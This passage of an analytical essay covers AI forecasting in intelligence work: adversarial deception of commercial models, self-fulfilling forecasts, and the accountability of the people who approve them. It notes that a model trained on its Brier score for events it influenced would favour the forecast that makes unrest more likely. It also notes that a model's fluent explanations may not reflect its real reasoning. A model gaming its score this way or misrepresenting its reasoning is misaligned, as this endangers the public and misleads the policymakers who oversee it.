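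An adversary can practise deceiving a model in a way it can't with a particular analyst. The CIA tries out many commercial models, and a foreign service may be able to rent the same ones. It could privately test hundreds of versions of a false story and publish whichever moved the forecast most. It would still be hampered by not knowing the agency's prompts, other sources or questions.

An adversary might learn some of this through a breach like the one in November 2026, when attackers got into an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts use to study public information. *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes security specialists who warned that a record of analysts' searches could reveal what American intelligence was watching and where its blind spots were. The attackers' identity remains unclear, and the warnings concern what they could have learned,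 not tampering with forecasts. Still, an agency should assume that adversaries know roughly what its models read. Using several models makes deception harder, provided that they don't all rely on the same few articles.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also go wrong because people believe it. Suppose a coup is 70% likely if the president does nothing and 20% likely if the president replaces the disloyal generals. The president will replace them only if the published forecast is 50% or higher. Any forecast that high lowers the true chance to 20%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 70%, so no single number can be right. The solution is to publish both numbers with their conditions: "70% if you do nothing and 20% if you replace the generals".

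Corrado Scognamillo's example, in which a warning of unrest prompts a crackdown, has a worse version. Suppose the crackdown enrages people and raises the chance of unrest from 20% to 90%. The president again acts on forecasts of 50% or more. Either 20% or 90% would then be accurate if published, so accuracy is no moral guide to choosing between them, even though the choice determines how likely unrest in Y becomes. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for publishing 20% and 0.09 for publishing 90%, so training a model to minimise its score on events it had influenced would favour the forecast that makes unrest more likely.

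Human forecasters create the same problem, and an analyst whose promotion depended on Brier scores would have the same bad incentive. But analysts can at least recognise what they are doing. A classified assessment also has few readers, so it usually affects events less than a public one. A public model's forecast may reach many governments on the same morning. If ten embassies evacuate because of one forecast for Y, the evacuations may start a panic.

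Learning from outcomes can also make forecasts worse. Suppose a model gives 100 warnings of a coup, each with a 60% chance, and governments act on all of them. They prevent half of the 60 coups that would have happened, so only 30 happen. If the developer adjusts the model to match, it will give the next 100 similar cases a 30% chance. Governments that act only on chances above 50% will then do nothing, and 60 coups will happen. Analysts can make the same mistake when they learn from warnings that seemed to be false alarms.

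An agency can avoid this mistake by recording what anyone did after each warning and basing the adjustment only on cases where no one acted. That is practical if a government occasionally sends an envoy to talk to the generals. It would be much harder in the system that Grunspan and colleagues describe, where the same teams forecast, intervene and learn all the time, so they would influence most outcomes.

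### What can the approver answer for?

American rules already make people responsible for what they do with a model's output. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a directive signed in January 2025 and since amended, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis derived from AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems and keep a register of models. They must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. The British study, subtitled *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, likewise leaves the body that writes an assessment responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI behind it.

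These rules establish who takes the blame, but they do not ensure that this person can explain the judgement, and policymakers often need an explanation. Policymakers delegate their sense-making to an intelligence service, as Martin puts it, so their main protection is being able to question its conclusions. They lose that protection if the analyst has delegated the same work to a model and can't answer their questions.

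Suppose an analyst approves a model's forecast that Y's ruling party has a 60% chance of losing its majority. The reader asks why the figure was 20% last month and what would bring it down again. Under Directive 203, analysts must explain changes in their judgements and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would alter them. With a stakeholder model, the analyst can compare this month's ratings with last month's and find that the army's position has moved. With an agent-based model, someone can trace a run step by step.

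A language model will also explain its conclusion if asked, probably fluently. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief leave judgement to people because they do not trust the model's explanation, which may not reflect why it reached its conclusion. An approver who passes that explanation on to the reader has not explained the conclusion, even if every sentence is plausible.

A good reply is that human analysts don't meet this standard either. The same practitioners admit that analysts have formed much of their judgement reflexively and recorded it poorly. A veteran who had written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used Directive 203's framework for expressing probability. People also explain their decisions with reasons they thought of afterwards. If agencies banned every judgement whose origins nobody could reconstruct, they would have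 to throw out a good deal of human work.

Sourcing rules solve a smaller part of the problem. ExecutiveGov reports that an intelligence community standard now covers how to cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI. In 2024 Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that analysts must be able to show "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". A citation can show where a fact came from, but not how much it contributed to the 60%.

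An approver can investigate this by having the analyst remove one report from the file and run the model again to see whether the forecast changes. The same test wouldn't work on a colleague, who can't forget the report and start afresh. But removing one report at a time can miss reports that matter. Suppose two informants both say that the army has abandoned the president. If the analyst removes either report, the forecast stays at 58%, but removing both lowers it to 25%. An approver who saw only the single removals would wrongly conclude that neither report mattered. In a file of 20 reports, removing each report and each pair takes 210 runs, or 2,100 if the analyst repeats each ten times because the model's answers vary. A computer can do this easily, but the agency has to keep the version of the model that made the forecast, because if a supplier has replaced it, the analyst will be testing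 a different model.

Such tests let the approver tell the reader that the forecast depends on two informants and would fall sharply if both were wrong. That is arguably a better answer than many analysts could give about their own forecasts, but it leaves out whatever the model learned in training. If the model forecasts 25% from an empty file, the approver knows its starting point but not what produced it.

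When a model's reasoning is hidden, an approver can rely on a good track record instead. A doctor can answer for prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often it works and what harm it does. Similarly, an approver can say, for example, that the model has made 500 similar forecasts, that its 60% forecasts came true about 60% of the time, and that this question resembles the others. The approver then answers for the decision to use the model rather than for each step of its reasoning. This also makes sense for products that no one reads before release, since the office that tested and released the system can be responsible for them. The law behind the analytic standards, quoted in *IC Analytic Standards*, allows for something similar when it calls for a responsible "individual or entity" to ensure that finished intelligence meets those standards.

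No record of that kind exists for most of the rare events governments worry about. If the person who approves such a forecast can't explain it by experiment either, the agency can use the signature to identify someone to discipline, but readers can't use it to judge whether to believe the number. Pfaff wants audit logs, and reviews after mistakes to establish whether an AI-derived judgement was to blame. Those would help the agency do better next time, but a policymaker who has to decide this week needs an analyst who can defend the forecast now. An analyst who can't defend it should say so in the assessment or leave the number out.
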